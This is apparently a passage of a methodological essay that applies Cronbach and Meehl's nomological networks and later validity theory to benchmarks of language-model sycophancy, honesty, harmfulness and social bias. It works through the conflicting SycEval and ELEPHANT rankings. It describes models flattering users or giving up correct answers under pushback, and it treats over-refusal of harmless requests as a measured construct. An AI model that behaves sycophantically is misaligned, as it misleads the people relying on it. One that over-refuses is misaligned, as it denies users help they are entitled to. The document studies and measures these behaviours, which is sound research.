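# Nomological networks for sycophancy, honesty, harmfulness and bias metrics in language models

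## Constructs, metrics and the behaviours of language models

A nomological network is a set of predicted relations that links an attribute nobody can observe directly to other attributes and to things people can measure. In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking such predictions to find out what a psychological test measures. Researchers now test AI language models and publish scores for sycophancy, honesty, harmfulness and social bias. Nobody can observe these attributes directly either, so each score needs an argument that it measures the attribute it is named after.

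Sycophancy metrics can lack a good argument that they measure sycophancy, which is, roughly, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than it should. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial models and found Google's Gemini the most sycophantic. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models and found Gemini the least sycophantic. These rankings alone don't show which test measures sycophancy, if either does.

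### Models, benchmarks and judges

A language model is a computer program that continues a given text, called the prompt, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers first train the program to predict the next piece across a very large amount of writing. The result is a base model, which may continue a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on chosen examples. The first round is usually supervised fine-tuning, which uses prompts paired with suitable responses. A later round often uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one human raters preferred.

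A benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. An item is one prompt together with whatever the scorer needs to score the response. When the answer is one letter out of four, a few lines of code can score it. For free text, researchers often use a second language model, called the judge, and give it written instructions on what to look for.

ELEPHANT works this way, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge. To check the judge, three people labelled 450 responses, and GPT-4o matched their majority verdict at least 83% of the time in every category. Its κ was at least 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. This is decent evidence that GPT-4o applies the written instructions roughly as people do, but agreement about the labels cannot establish whether those instructions describe sycophancy.

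Some researchers instead train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers the model computes between prompt and response. For example, they might record that activity for thousands of true and false sentences and train the probe to tell the two sets apart.

### How Gemini came both first and last

Fanous and colleagues asked each model mathematical and medical questions and objected to its answer, either after it had answered or in advance. The objections ranged over four strengths, from a simple "I think you are wrong" to an invented citation. They counted a response as sycophantic if the answer then changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. By this measure, the models were sycophantic in 58.19% of cases, with Gemini-1.5-Pro at 62.47% and ChatGPT-4o lowest at 56.71%.

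SycEval counts changes in either direction as sycophancy, and changes from wrong to right account for 43.52 of the 58.19 points, so about three quarters of what it counts as sycophancy consists of corrections. Gemini changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 9.25% of cases, the lowest figure of the three models Fanous and colleagues tested. Defining sycophancy as giving up a correct answer would therefore reverse the ranking on the same data. That ranking is also uncertain, because both figures depend partly on accuracy: a model that starts out wrong more often has more answers to correct and fewer to abandon.

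The prompts in ELEPHANT are requests for advice, statements that rest on a doubtful assumption, and posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The judge labels whether each response validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance, or accepts the user's framing of the situation. On most of the material, the score is the model's rate minus the rate among human replies, so zero means that the model does these things as often as people do. On 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, Gemini scored lowest, with −0.01 for validation and −0.21 for framing, compared with 0.76 and 0.34 for GPT-4o. On general advice, however, Gemini scored 0.52 for validation, slightly above the average.

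Cheng and colleagues call their result the reverse of SycEval's, and *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites the reversal as a sign that the field uses one word for several behaviours. But ELEPHANT tested Gemini-1.5-Flash, whereas SycEval tested Gemini-1.5-Pro, so some of the reversal could be a difference between the two models. The first version of the ELEPHANT paper, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), attributes the SycEval result to Flash, which SycEval did not include.

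The wording of the prompts may also affect SycEval's results. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed that SycEval's weaker objections sometimes name an alternative answer and sometimes just express doubt. When they added a named answer to objections that lacked one, the share of responses that followed the user rose by between 14.1 and 49.5 percentage points. They also moved the formatting instruction from the objection into the original question. On the same 36 items, this raised the rate of giving in by 19.0 points for one small model and lowered it by 7.8 for another. Gupta and colleagues used small open models, so their results cannot be used to correct SycEval's ranking. But they show that an incidental choice of wording can shift two models in opposite directions, each by more than Gemini's lead over ChatGPT on SycEval, which was less than 6 points.

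### Six behaviours and how to score them

The table gives working definitions. Researchers dispute several of them, sycophancy most of all, but they are enough to start with.

| Term | Working definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The model agrees with, praises or defers to the user beyond what the facts or the situation warrant. | A user answers a correct sum with "are you sure?", and the model changes it. |
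| Honesty | The model asserts only what it internally represents as true. | A model that gives the right answer in a plain quiz still gives it when the prompt offers a reward for a false one. |
| Harmfulness | The model's output injures people or helps someone to injure them. | The model supplies working instructions for a bomb. |
| Refusal | The model declines to do what the prompt asks. | The model declines to write an email meant to steal passwords. |
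| Over-refusal | The model refuses requests that are harmless. | The model declines to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. |
| Social bias | The model treats or describes people differently according to their social group when nothing relevant differs. | Two job applications, identical except for the name, get different ratings. |

Anyone can see refusal in a single response. The others are constructs, which are attributes that people do not observe directly and have to infer from several kinds of evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts them with a person's height, which people can measure directly with a tape measure. A metric is a fixed procedure that turns a model's outputs or internal activity into a score said to measure a construct. SycEval's percentage is a metric, as is each of ELEPHANT's.

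A single metric can pick up two constructs. Cheng and colleagues tested models on posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. The models wrongly cleared the poster more often than average when the post mentioned a husband or boyfriend, and less often when it mentioned a wife or girlfriend. The test was built to measure sycophancy, but it also picked up what looks like social bias.

It helps to know whether a score is repeatable before asking what it measures. Reliability is the share of variation in a score that would reappear if someone repeated the measurement. Suppose a team scores twenty models and the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is 100. If 80 comes from differences between models that reappear on a second run, and 20 from differences that do not, the reliability is 0.80.

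A score can be highly reliable and still useless. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, but a tester can switch the randomness off so that the model always gives its most likely response. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model that gives in to the user in 20% of randomly sampled responses would then score 0% on every run, because its most likely response is not to give in. They drew 20 responses per item to avoid this.

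The other basic tool is the correlation coefficient r, which summarises how closely two sets of scores move together. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises, in a straight line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. For scores x and y with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Observed correlations tend to be moderate. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.51 across models between two of its metrics, a sycophancy rate and a regression rate. Squaring r gives the share of variation the two metrics have in common, which here is about a quarter.

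This worked example uses the two benchmarks from the puzzle, SycEval and ELEPHANT. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran versions of both on the same three open models, which avoids the problem with Pro and Flash. They also tested each model at several points in its training. For SycEval they counted only changes from right to wrong answers, and for ELEPHANT they averaged four of its rates without subtracting a human baseline. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

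| Model | SycEval: base | SycEval: after supervised fine-tuning | SycEval: final | ELEPHANT: base | ELEPHANT: after supervised fine-tuning | ELEPHANT: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 67.9 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 74.0 |

In the two "final" columns, the SycEval scores lie −9.5, 15.8 and −6.4 points from their mean, and the ELEPHANT scores lie −3.9, 8.4 and −4.4 points from theirs. The products of each pair sum to about 198 and the divisor is about 200, so r is 0.99. Three models are far too few for r to be meaningful, and this value depends entirely on OLMo 3, which scores high on both metrics. Without it, SmolLM3 has the lower SycEval score and the higher ELEPHANT score of the two remaining models, so r becomes −1.

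In all three models, the SycEval score falls from the base version to the fine-tuned one, while the ELEPHANT score rises by at least 27 points. Base models are awkward to test, and Yang and colleagues had to discard the models' incoherent responses, so the size of these changes deserves some caution. Still, the benchmarks disagree even on the same models, and if both measured one thing, the same training should move both scores in the same direction.

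### Why there is no answer key

Checking both metrics against a criterion, an independent measure that everyone already accepts, would settle such a dispute, but sycophancy has no accepted criterion. Thermometer makers do have one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that temperature scales have physical anchors such as the freezing point of water. The candidate criteria for sycophancy each fail in a different way.

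Experts could vote on which behaviours count as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours qualify. Most recognised flattery and unwarranted praise. They split over softened feedback and the avoidance of criticism, which are close to what ELEPHANT scores. A panel like that cannot produce an answer key for the contested cases, which are also where the benchmarks differ.

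Facts could serve as the baseline for sums and medical questions, though SycEval shows that knowing the right answer does not settle whether accepting a correction is sycophantic. Requests for advice often have no right answer. Cheng and colleagues use crowdsourced human replies as a practical baseline and say that ideal behaviour remains an open question. They had no human replies for the assumption-laden statements, so they set the baseline at 0.5, offered 0 as an alternative, and left the choice to the reader. Gemini scores 0.28 on those items with a baseline of 0.5 and 0.78 with a baseline of 0.

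Users' approval is an even worse criterion, because sycophantic responses tend to get it. In the human preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined, the preferred responses were more validating than the others.

Researchers can create a criterion by instructing one chatbot to flatter and another not to. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that raters, including three language models, could reliably tell such pairs apart. This is a useful minimum test for a metric, but a metric can pass it and still rank ordinary models in the wrong order.

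The other constructs also lack a usable criterion, but for different reasons. A criterion for honesty would be an independent record of what the model represents as true, which nobody has. Harm mostly happens after the conversation ends, and it depends on who asked and what they did next. A criterion for social bias requires a decision about which differences in treatment are justified, and people disagree about that for reasons unrelated to language models.

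### How benchmark makers check their work

If no criterion is available, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, and benchmark makers have a mixed record of supplying it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024 and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then coded the selected papers, separating the phenomenon a benchmark is about from the task and the scoring rule. In the GSM8K benchmark, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right number.

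Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined their phenomenon. Nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were of phenomena with many possible definitions or no clear one, and the reviewers give harmlessness as an example. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of them cannot tell whether a difference between two models exceeds the noise.

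Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% presented evidence that their benchmark measures what it should. Bean and colleagues set a low standard for this evidence, counting papers that used realistic tasks and papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark for a similar phenomenon, the kind of comparison that revealed the Gemini reversal. The coding was somewhat inconsistent, and when reviewers coded 46 of the papers a second time, agreement averaged 0.524 on a chance-corrected scale like κ. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

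Safety benchmarks do no better. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that only 79, or 38%, explicitly ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. They describe their counts as indicative rather than exact, but the shortfall is too large for coding errors to explain. Grounding is also a low bar, because a benchmark can faithfully cite a regulation's definition of hate speech and still produce scores that track something else, such as the number of rude words in a response.

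A model's refusal rate can be a poor measure of the harm it is meant to indicate. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests on one benchmark and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. But in a large set of logged conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of queries and sexual ones 5.93%. By this measure, the model would comply with a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and with a sexual one about once in 110, a roughly 800-fold difference. The review prints a smaller figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs. Even the frequency-adjusted rate only estimates how often the model complies and does not measure whether anyone is harmed as a result.

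## The nomological network as an account of what a test measures

In the early 1950s, psychologists usually validated a test by correlating its scores with a criterion. An employer who doesn't care whether applicants can arrange blocks, for example, will still use a block test if its scores predict good work. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered tests that have no trustworthy criterion. They imagine a psychologist who treats counting the dots in a printed figure as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient does not count the dots but gets a high rating, partly because the psychiatrist saw the patient straighten a desk blotter. Straightening blotters may be no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so it is arbitrary to treat the rating as the standard and doubt only the test. The labels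 people gave ELEPHANT's responses are open to doubt in much the same way.

Cronbach and Meehl proposed to treat "this test measures rigidity" as a scientific hypothesis like any other.

### Six principles and three kinds of law

Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea in six principles, which in plainer words are these:

1. To make clear what something is means to state the laws in which it occurs. The interlocking system of laws is the nomological network (*nomos* is Greek for "law").
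2. A law may link observable quantities to each other, a construct to an observable quantity, or one construct to another. It may be statistical or strict.
3. Scientists may use a construct only if it occurs in a network in which at least some laws involve observable quantities. A long derivation may separate the construct from the observation.
4. Learning more about a construct means adding to its network or making the network more definite.
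5. Researchers may add a construct or a law if it yields predictions that observation confirms, or if it lets them predict the same observations with fewer laws. When observations do not fit, they have some freedom in choosing what to change.
6. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, although they measure the two in entirely different ways.

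The principle that different procedures can measure the same attribute applies to the dispute between SycEval and ELEPHANT. SycEval challenges a model's calculations, while ELEPHANT asks a model who was wrong in a quarrel. Both could still measure sycophancy, but that would require a theory that ties their results to one attribute, which a shared name does not provide.

The table illustrates the kinds of law. The sycophancy examples are candidates for a network, not established findings.

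| Kind of law | Anxiety | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Observable to observable | Students whose palms sweat under threat of failing psychology also sweat under threat of failing mathematics. | Models that drop a right answer after "I think you are wrong" also drop it after an invented citation. |
| Construct to observable | People prone to anxiety sweat more when they hear that they have failed an exam. | More sycophantic models drop more right answers when a user objects. |
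| Construct to construct | People prone to anxiety are also prone to depression. | More sycophantic models are less honest. |

Cronbach and Meehl expected tough-minded readers to worry that, under their approach, any test could be called valid given a plausible enough explanation of its scores. They answered that a claim of validity needs "explicit, public steps of inference" from the construct to the observation. Merely explaining why the scores make sense rationalises the test without validating it.

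They also admitted that psychology rarely has a tidy network, and gave the "psychopathic deviate" scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, as an awkward example. Psychologists built the scale from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, school students whose classmates thought them irresponsible, and professional actors. It is hard to write one description of behaviour that covers both the hunters and the actors. Yet clinicians who know the scale would readily guess all these results, which suggests that they share at least a sketch of a theory. This is a fair point in favour of constructs, but an unwritten theory does not meet the demand for public inference, and the claim that any clinician would have predicted a result is much weaker evidence than a prediction someone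 wrote down beforehand.

### Test X and the readings that compete to explain it

To illustrate the method, Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for a tester who only wants to predict sweating. A tester who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic aspiration, and ambitious students may also sweat over a failed exam. One way to find out is to threaten people with losing money and measure how much they sweat. X should still predict who sweats if it measures proneness to anxiety, but not if it measures academic aspiration.

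Cronbach and Meehl then add further made-up results. The two right-hand columns spell out what each reading would lead one to expect.

| Result for test X | If X measures anxiety proneness | If X measures academic aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| .50 with sweating after news of a failed exam | Expected | Expected |
| .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of "tenseness" | Expected | No clear expectation |
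| .55 with loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shock | Expected | Not expected |
| .68 with the Taylor Anxiety scale | Expected | Not expected |
| Mean score falls from anxiety patients to depressed patients, then "normal" people, then psychopathic personalities | Expected | Not expected |
| Near zero with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation | Expected | Contrary to expectation |

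The original correlation of .50 cannot distinguish between the two interpretations. The near-zero correlations count most against the aspiration interpretation, because people with strong academic ambitions should differ from others in their career aims and values. But that inference assumes a law about academic aspiration that the study of test X has not checked. Ruling out a rival interpretation therefore requires assuming part of the rival's network.

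The results also fit other interpretations of the test. It could measure general emotional reactivity, which would predict anger and excitement as well as fear, and this interpretation fits every row about as well as anxiety does. Cronbach and Meehl make their conclusion conditional for this sort of reason, saying they would have substantial confidence that the test measures anxiety if the current theory of anxiety can accommodate the positive correlations and does not predict correlations where they found none.

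A test's relation to another variable can also be too strong. The psychologists Thurstone and Chave supported their scale of attitudes toward the church by showing that church members and people who did not attend scored differently. Perfect separation of the two groups would have counted against the scale, because some people who don't attend church think well of it. Likewise, Cronbach and Meehl would suspect an intelligence item that correlated .95 with age among schoolchildren. A harmfulness metric that correlated .95 with the number of rude words in a response would be equally suspect.

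### Outgrowing a criterion, and putting bounds on validity

The notion of temperature began with the fact that some objects feel hotter than others. A rising column of mercury doesn't resemble hotness, but according to Cronbach and Meehl, people came to trust it because its readings agreed statistically with touch, different observers got the same reading, and using it made other results more regular. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost linearly with it. Eventually the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of particles, explained why the mercury expands, and by then nobody would have trusted touch over a thermometer.

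Similarly, the Binet intelligence scale first gained acceptance because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. Half a century later, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would keep the score and ask what had misled the teachers or held the child back.

A sycophancy metric could in principle become a better measure than the human labels it started from. To do so, it would have to make other findings more regular, for instance by being a better predictor than the labels of how models treat users in new situations. Gemini's rank instead reverses between SycEval and ELEPHANT, which makes the findings less regular.

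Since no test is a pure measure of its construct, Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state how much of the variance in the scores comes from the construct. They thought researchers could rarely give an exact figure but could set bounds on it. Their example is a test of creativity, with creativity defined as independent of knowledge. The test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge and .60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity.

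The reasoning is easier to follow with the score T written as a sum,

T = aC + bK + e

where C is creativity, K is knowledge and e is everything else. T, C and K all have a variance of 1, and the three parts are uncorrelated. The share of variance from creativity is then a², the share from knowledge is b², and together they cannot exceed 1.

If the arithmetic test shares only knowledge with T, its correlation with T is at most b. So b is at least .40, b² is at least .16, and creativity accounts for at most 84% of the variance. If the puzzle shares only creativity with T, its correlation with T is at most a. So a is at least .60, and creativity accounts for at least 36% of the variance. If both conditions hold, creativity accounts for between 36% and 84%.

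Cronbach and Meehl call the lower bound tentative because the puzzle and the test might also share something irrelevant. Suppose the puzzle depends on creativity with a weight of .7 and on knowledge with a weight of .6, and b is exactly .40. The puzzle's correlation with T is then .7a + .6 × .40. Setting this to .60 gives a = .51, so creativity accounts for only 26% of the variance, well below the supposed minimum. If knowing things is part of being creative, the correlation with arithmetic is no longer evidence of contamination, and the upper bound of 84% no longer holds either.

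Schimmack (2021) complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists followed the advice to quantify validity. Limited evidence from multi-method studies suggests that about 30 to 50% of the variance in rating scales is valid. Schimmack also thinks Cronbach and Meehl would have written their networks as structural equation models if these had existed in 1955. These models are sets of equations that link unobserved variables to each other and to observed scores. The equation for T above is a very small example.

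### The argument and the objections to it

Put as an argument, the position rests on five premises:

1. A construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs.
2. If a test measures the construct, its scores will follow those laws.
3. If the scores follow the laws across varied predictions, the test probably measures the construct.
4. This evidence supports an interpretation of the scores.
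5. Researchers can state enough of the laws in advance to make the check a hard one.

Denny Borsboom argues against the premise about meaning. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Borsboom (2017) explains the reasoning at more length in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, an online copy of a doctoral dissertation that predates the article. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning but refer to the same planet, Venus. Similarly, a network can give the word "intelligence" a meaning, but a test has to respond to what the word refers to.

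Borsboom adds that psychological networks are too loose even to settle what a construct means. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, then many other things qualify too, perhaps including years of schooling. Cronbach and Meehl conceded that an incomplete network leaves a construct vague. Borsboom thinks the problem is worse, because the description fits several quite different attributes. The same problem arises with language models, where "whatever makes a model abandon right answers" fits both sycophancy and a poor grasp of arithmetic.

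This objection is strong against anyone who thinks the network is all there is to a construct. It is less clear whether Cronbach and Meehl thought so. They define a construct as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", which sounds like something that exists and affects the scores. Ramminger and Jacobs (2024), in *Primacy of theory?*, note that scholars still disagree about how to read the 1955 paper, and that Cronbach later had doubts about its positivist language. Positivists wanted to use theoretical terms without committing themselves to unobservable things. A reader can reject the positivism and still use the network as a guide to where an attribute should show up.

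Valid scores do not always follow the network's laws. Ramminger and Jacobs retell an example from Borsboom and colleagues in which someone measures a set of rods that all have the same length. The metre stick works, but its readings do not vary, so their correlation with anything else is undefined. Correlations are also undefined for a harmfulness benchmark on which every model scores zero.

Cronbach and Meehl mention another exception, which is that two tests of the same construct can fail to correlate if a second attribute raises one score and lowers the other. This probably happens in SycEval, where differences in accuracy push the right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right rates in opposite directions. Both rates could reflect a readiness to give in and still show little correlation across models.

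Much of the disagreement is about whether successful predictions show that the test measures the construct. Borsboom points out that the loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning may correlate perfectly, because both depend on the electrical discharge and how far away it is, yet nobody would conclude that they are the same thing. Since almost everything in the social sciences correlates with everything else to some extent, a purely correlational account would also make every test slightly valid for everything. This objection applies less to Cronbach and Meehl than it seems, because they ask for a pattern of high and low correlations and also recommend experiments. But they have no rule that excludes a score that fits the whole pattern for the wrong reason.

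Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study how the attribute produces the scores. Ramminger and Jacobs illustrate the difference with a questionnaire item meant to measure conscientiousness. A researcher following Cronbach and Meehl might predict that people's answers will correlate with their punctuality, while one following Borsboom and colleagues would need a theory of what happens when someone answers. The theory might be that conscientious people read the item carefully, notice an ambiguity and answer differently from people who skim.

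The psychologist Susan Embretson had already separated these two kinds of evidence in 1983. "Construct representation" concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge people use to answer the items, and "nomothetic span" concerns how the scores correlate with other measures. A test can have strong evidence of one kind and weak evidence of the other.

The distinction is useful for language models, which may change an answer because the user seems annoyed, because they have redone the sum, or because the objection came with a new formatting instruction. SycEval counts all of these changes alike, and correlations with other benchmarks may not reveal that its score combines different causes. Gupta and colleagues collected evidence about the process behind the changes by moving the formatting instruction.

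On the causal account in Borsboom's dissertation, validity is all-or-nothing. A test is valid if the attribute exists and affects the scores, and how well the test measures it is a separate question. This also has the odd consequence that a metric would be a valid measure of sycophancy even if sycophancy accounted for 2% of the variance and response length for the rest. SycEval and ELEPHANT could both easily meet that standard, so it would not help anyone choose between them. Cronbach and Meehl's percentages, though rough, are more useful for that.

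The 1955 paper already treated validation as a matter of interpretation: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Later theorists took this much further. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues for a unified concept of validity that includes the values behind a score's interpretation and the social consequences of using it. Michael Kane asks test users to set out the inferences and assumptions that lead from a score to its interpretation and use, and then to examine each one. For a refusal benchmark, the inferences might run from 500 test prompts to harmful requests in general, then to requests that real users make, and finally to a decision to release the model. The benchmark could support the earlier inferences and still be a poor basis for the decision.

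In *The end of construct validity*, Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2011) object that it is absurd to make validity depend on the evidence for an interpretation. Chemists once believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release. On the interpretive view, readings of phlogiston were valid until chemists refuted the theory and invalid afterwards, even though phlogiston never existed. A defender of this view can reasonably reply that well-supported beliefs sometimes turn out to be false, but that requires giving up the ordinary sense of "valid", in which a valid test measures what it should. Kane's chain of inferences is still useful for organising evidence, but whether the metric responds to the attribute should be asked separately.

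The remaining premise, that researchers can state the laws in advance, is the one that most often fails in practice. Borsboom calls psychology's networks "nomological sketchwork", and Schimmack quotes Kane as saying that "in most areas of research, the required theory is lacking". Schimmack is more hopeful than Kane, because industrial psychologists have estimated validity with rudimentary causal theories.

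In the late 1980s, Cronbach distinguished a strong and a weak programme for validating tests. In the strong programme, researchers make their theory as explicit as they can and then look for results that would count against it. In the weak programme, they accept any correlation between the test and another variable as evidence. Because almost any result would meet this standard, meeting it provides little support for the theory. For example, a moderate correlation between two sycophancy metrics supports the theory only if the theory ruled out some possible values. Predicting only a positive correlation rules out very little when both metrics come from similar prompts. The multitrait-multimethod matrix addresses this problem by comparing correlations within and between methods.

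### Freiesleben's case for using networks with language models

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares these accounts for benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning, and rejects the causal account because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble reasoning. Researchers who study models' internal mechanisms have mostly explained narrow things, such as how a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge or adds numbers. Freiesleben also thinks it would be too restrictive to stop talking about models' abilities until someone finds the mechanism, since such talk helps people predict what models will do.

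Messick and Kane's inferential account avoids this difficulty, but Freiesleben thinks it doesn't specify well enough what the construct is. Kane himself accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically depend on a nomological network. The remaining option is Cronbach and Meehl's account, which gives a construct definite content without requiring anyone to show that it exists inside the model.

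Freiesleben proposes that researchers choose a network before they write a benchmark. For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities. The theory has three layers, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would design benchmarks for the tasks, combine the results into scores for the abilities, and check whether those scores correlate as the theory implies. Reasoning should correlate with working memory and, in Freiesleben's example, be independent of emotional intelligence. The theory might turn out to be wrong for models, but starting from it keeps "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning.

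Borsboom objects that nomological networks are too loose to pick out a construct. Freiesleben attributes this looseness to psychology's networks rather than to the approach itself, since it is hard to test the same people on dozens of constructs but easy to run dozens more benchmarks on the same language model. Freiesleben also points to research that characterises terms by their relations to other terms. Another objection is that correlations are never enough. Freiesleben answers that a causal structure, if one exists, will produce systematic correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. If no such structure exists, the fit still partly justifies using human psychological words for models.

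The point about benchmarks being easy to run is the weakest part of this reply. More benchmarks produce more correlations, but Borsboom's complaint is that the theory rules out too little, and running more tests does not change what it rules out. If most benchmark scores rise together as models improve, a hundred more positive correlations will fit reasoning, memory and general knowledge equally well. The number of models also limits how precisely correlations across them can be estimated, however many benchmarks are run.

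Appealing to relations between terms does not help much either. A benchmark called "reasoning" may respond to the same thing as a benchmark called "memory", even though the two words occur in different contexts in text.

A fit with the predicted correlations is also not strictly necessary. The rods of equal length are one example, and the two SycEval rates would be another if accuracy affected them in opposite directions. This is a small correction in practice, because a missing correlation still needs an explanation, and opposing influences are a specific explanation that someone can test.

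Freiesleben may also overstate how hard the causal account is to apply. Developers can train copies of a model that differ in one respect, and researchers can alter a model's internal activity directly. These methods would not establish that a single attribute called sycophancy exists, but they make causal claims easier to test in language models than in people, since psychologists cannot raise thousands of children with slightly different temperaments and compare their test scores.

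Freiesleben's example works because psychologists have spent decades developing Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a theory of human abilities. Sycophancy, honesty, harmfulness and bias are not abilities, and the theory does not cover them. Anyone validating a metric for one of these therefore has to write most of the network from scratch.

Still, the choice between the two accounts affects practical work less than the dispute suggests. Borsboom accepts that a mismatch between theory and data means something is wrong somewhere, so both camps have reason to write down predictions and test them. They disagree when every prediction succeeds. Suppose a sycophancy metric shows all the expected correlations, but only because sycophantic models write longer responses and the metric gives longer responses higher scores. On the causal account, the metric does not measure sycophancy. To reject the metric,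 a defender of networks would have to add a law that it violates, such as that padding a response with neutral text leaves the score unchanged. It seems best to treat the network as evidence about an attribute, not as its definition, and to include as many laws about interventions as possible.

### When users do not share a network

Cronbach and Meehl concluded that "public validation is impossible" unless users accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. Anyone who rejects the test maker's theory has to validate the test again for their own purposes.

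The two psychologists could simply use different words for what each calls aggressiveness. That is harder with "harm" and "bias", because those words carry a judgement. A model that scores high on "bias" looks defective, and a company or regulator may act on the score, so people have a reason to fight over how the word is defined.

Suppose a model rates job applications slightly higher when the name suggests a group that employers have long excluded. One user counts any difference in treatment as bias, while another counts only differences that add to an existing disadvantage. If a metric flags this model as biased, the result is evidence that the metric is valid under the first user's network, but evidence against its validity under the second's. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because the users disagree about what counts as bias. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued in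 *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) that many disputes about how to measure fairness are really disputes about what fairness is.

Cronbach and Meehl expected research to make constructs less vague, so that psychologists could say what anxiety is once they knew all the laws that involve it. This expectation does not fully apply to constructs that are partly evaluative, such as harmfulness. Researchers cannot discover whether offending someone is a harm, or how much risk an adult may choose to run, in the way they can discover how often a model's medical advice injures someone. Sycophancy is also partly evaluative, since it means agreeing more than one should. The experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed may have split over softened feedback because they disagree about when tact is a fault, and not only because they lack data.

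Users who disagree can still share part of a network. Both users of the bias metric would expect it to flag a model that rates the excluded group lower, and both would doubt a metric that didn't. A benchmark maker can test the shared predictions publicly and report the disputed ones separately, with the definition each depends on. "Valid for bias" then becomes "valid for bias in the sense of any difference in treatment", a more modest claim that other people can check.

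Messick's broader view is also most useful here, because it requires validators to defend value judgements as well. Freiesleben grants that the nomological account would benefit from the inferential tradition when researchers consider the legal and ethical implications of scores. They already consider these implications for harm and bias metrics, so the case for using networks alone is weaker there than for a reasoning benchmark.

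Splitting a contested construct into narrower ones removes some of the disagreement. People who cannot agree on "harmfulness" may agree on what counts as help with building a weapon, or as an insult. The disagreement returns when someone combines the narrower measures into one score. Suppose one model complies with 2% of weapons requests and 20% of requests for insults, while another complies with 6% and 8%. With equal weights, the first model scores 11 and the second 7, so the first looks more harmful. If weapons count for 80% of the total, the scores are 5.6 and 6.4, and the order reverses. Each rate can be tested against its own network, but a benchmark maker cannot use correlations to determine how many insults are as bad as one set of working instructions for a weapon.

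## Agreement between methods and separation between constructs

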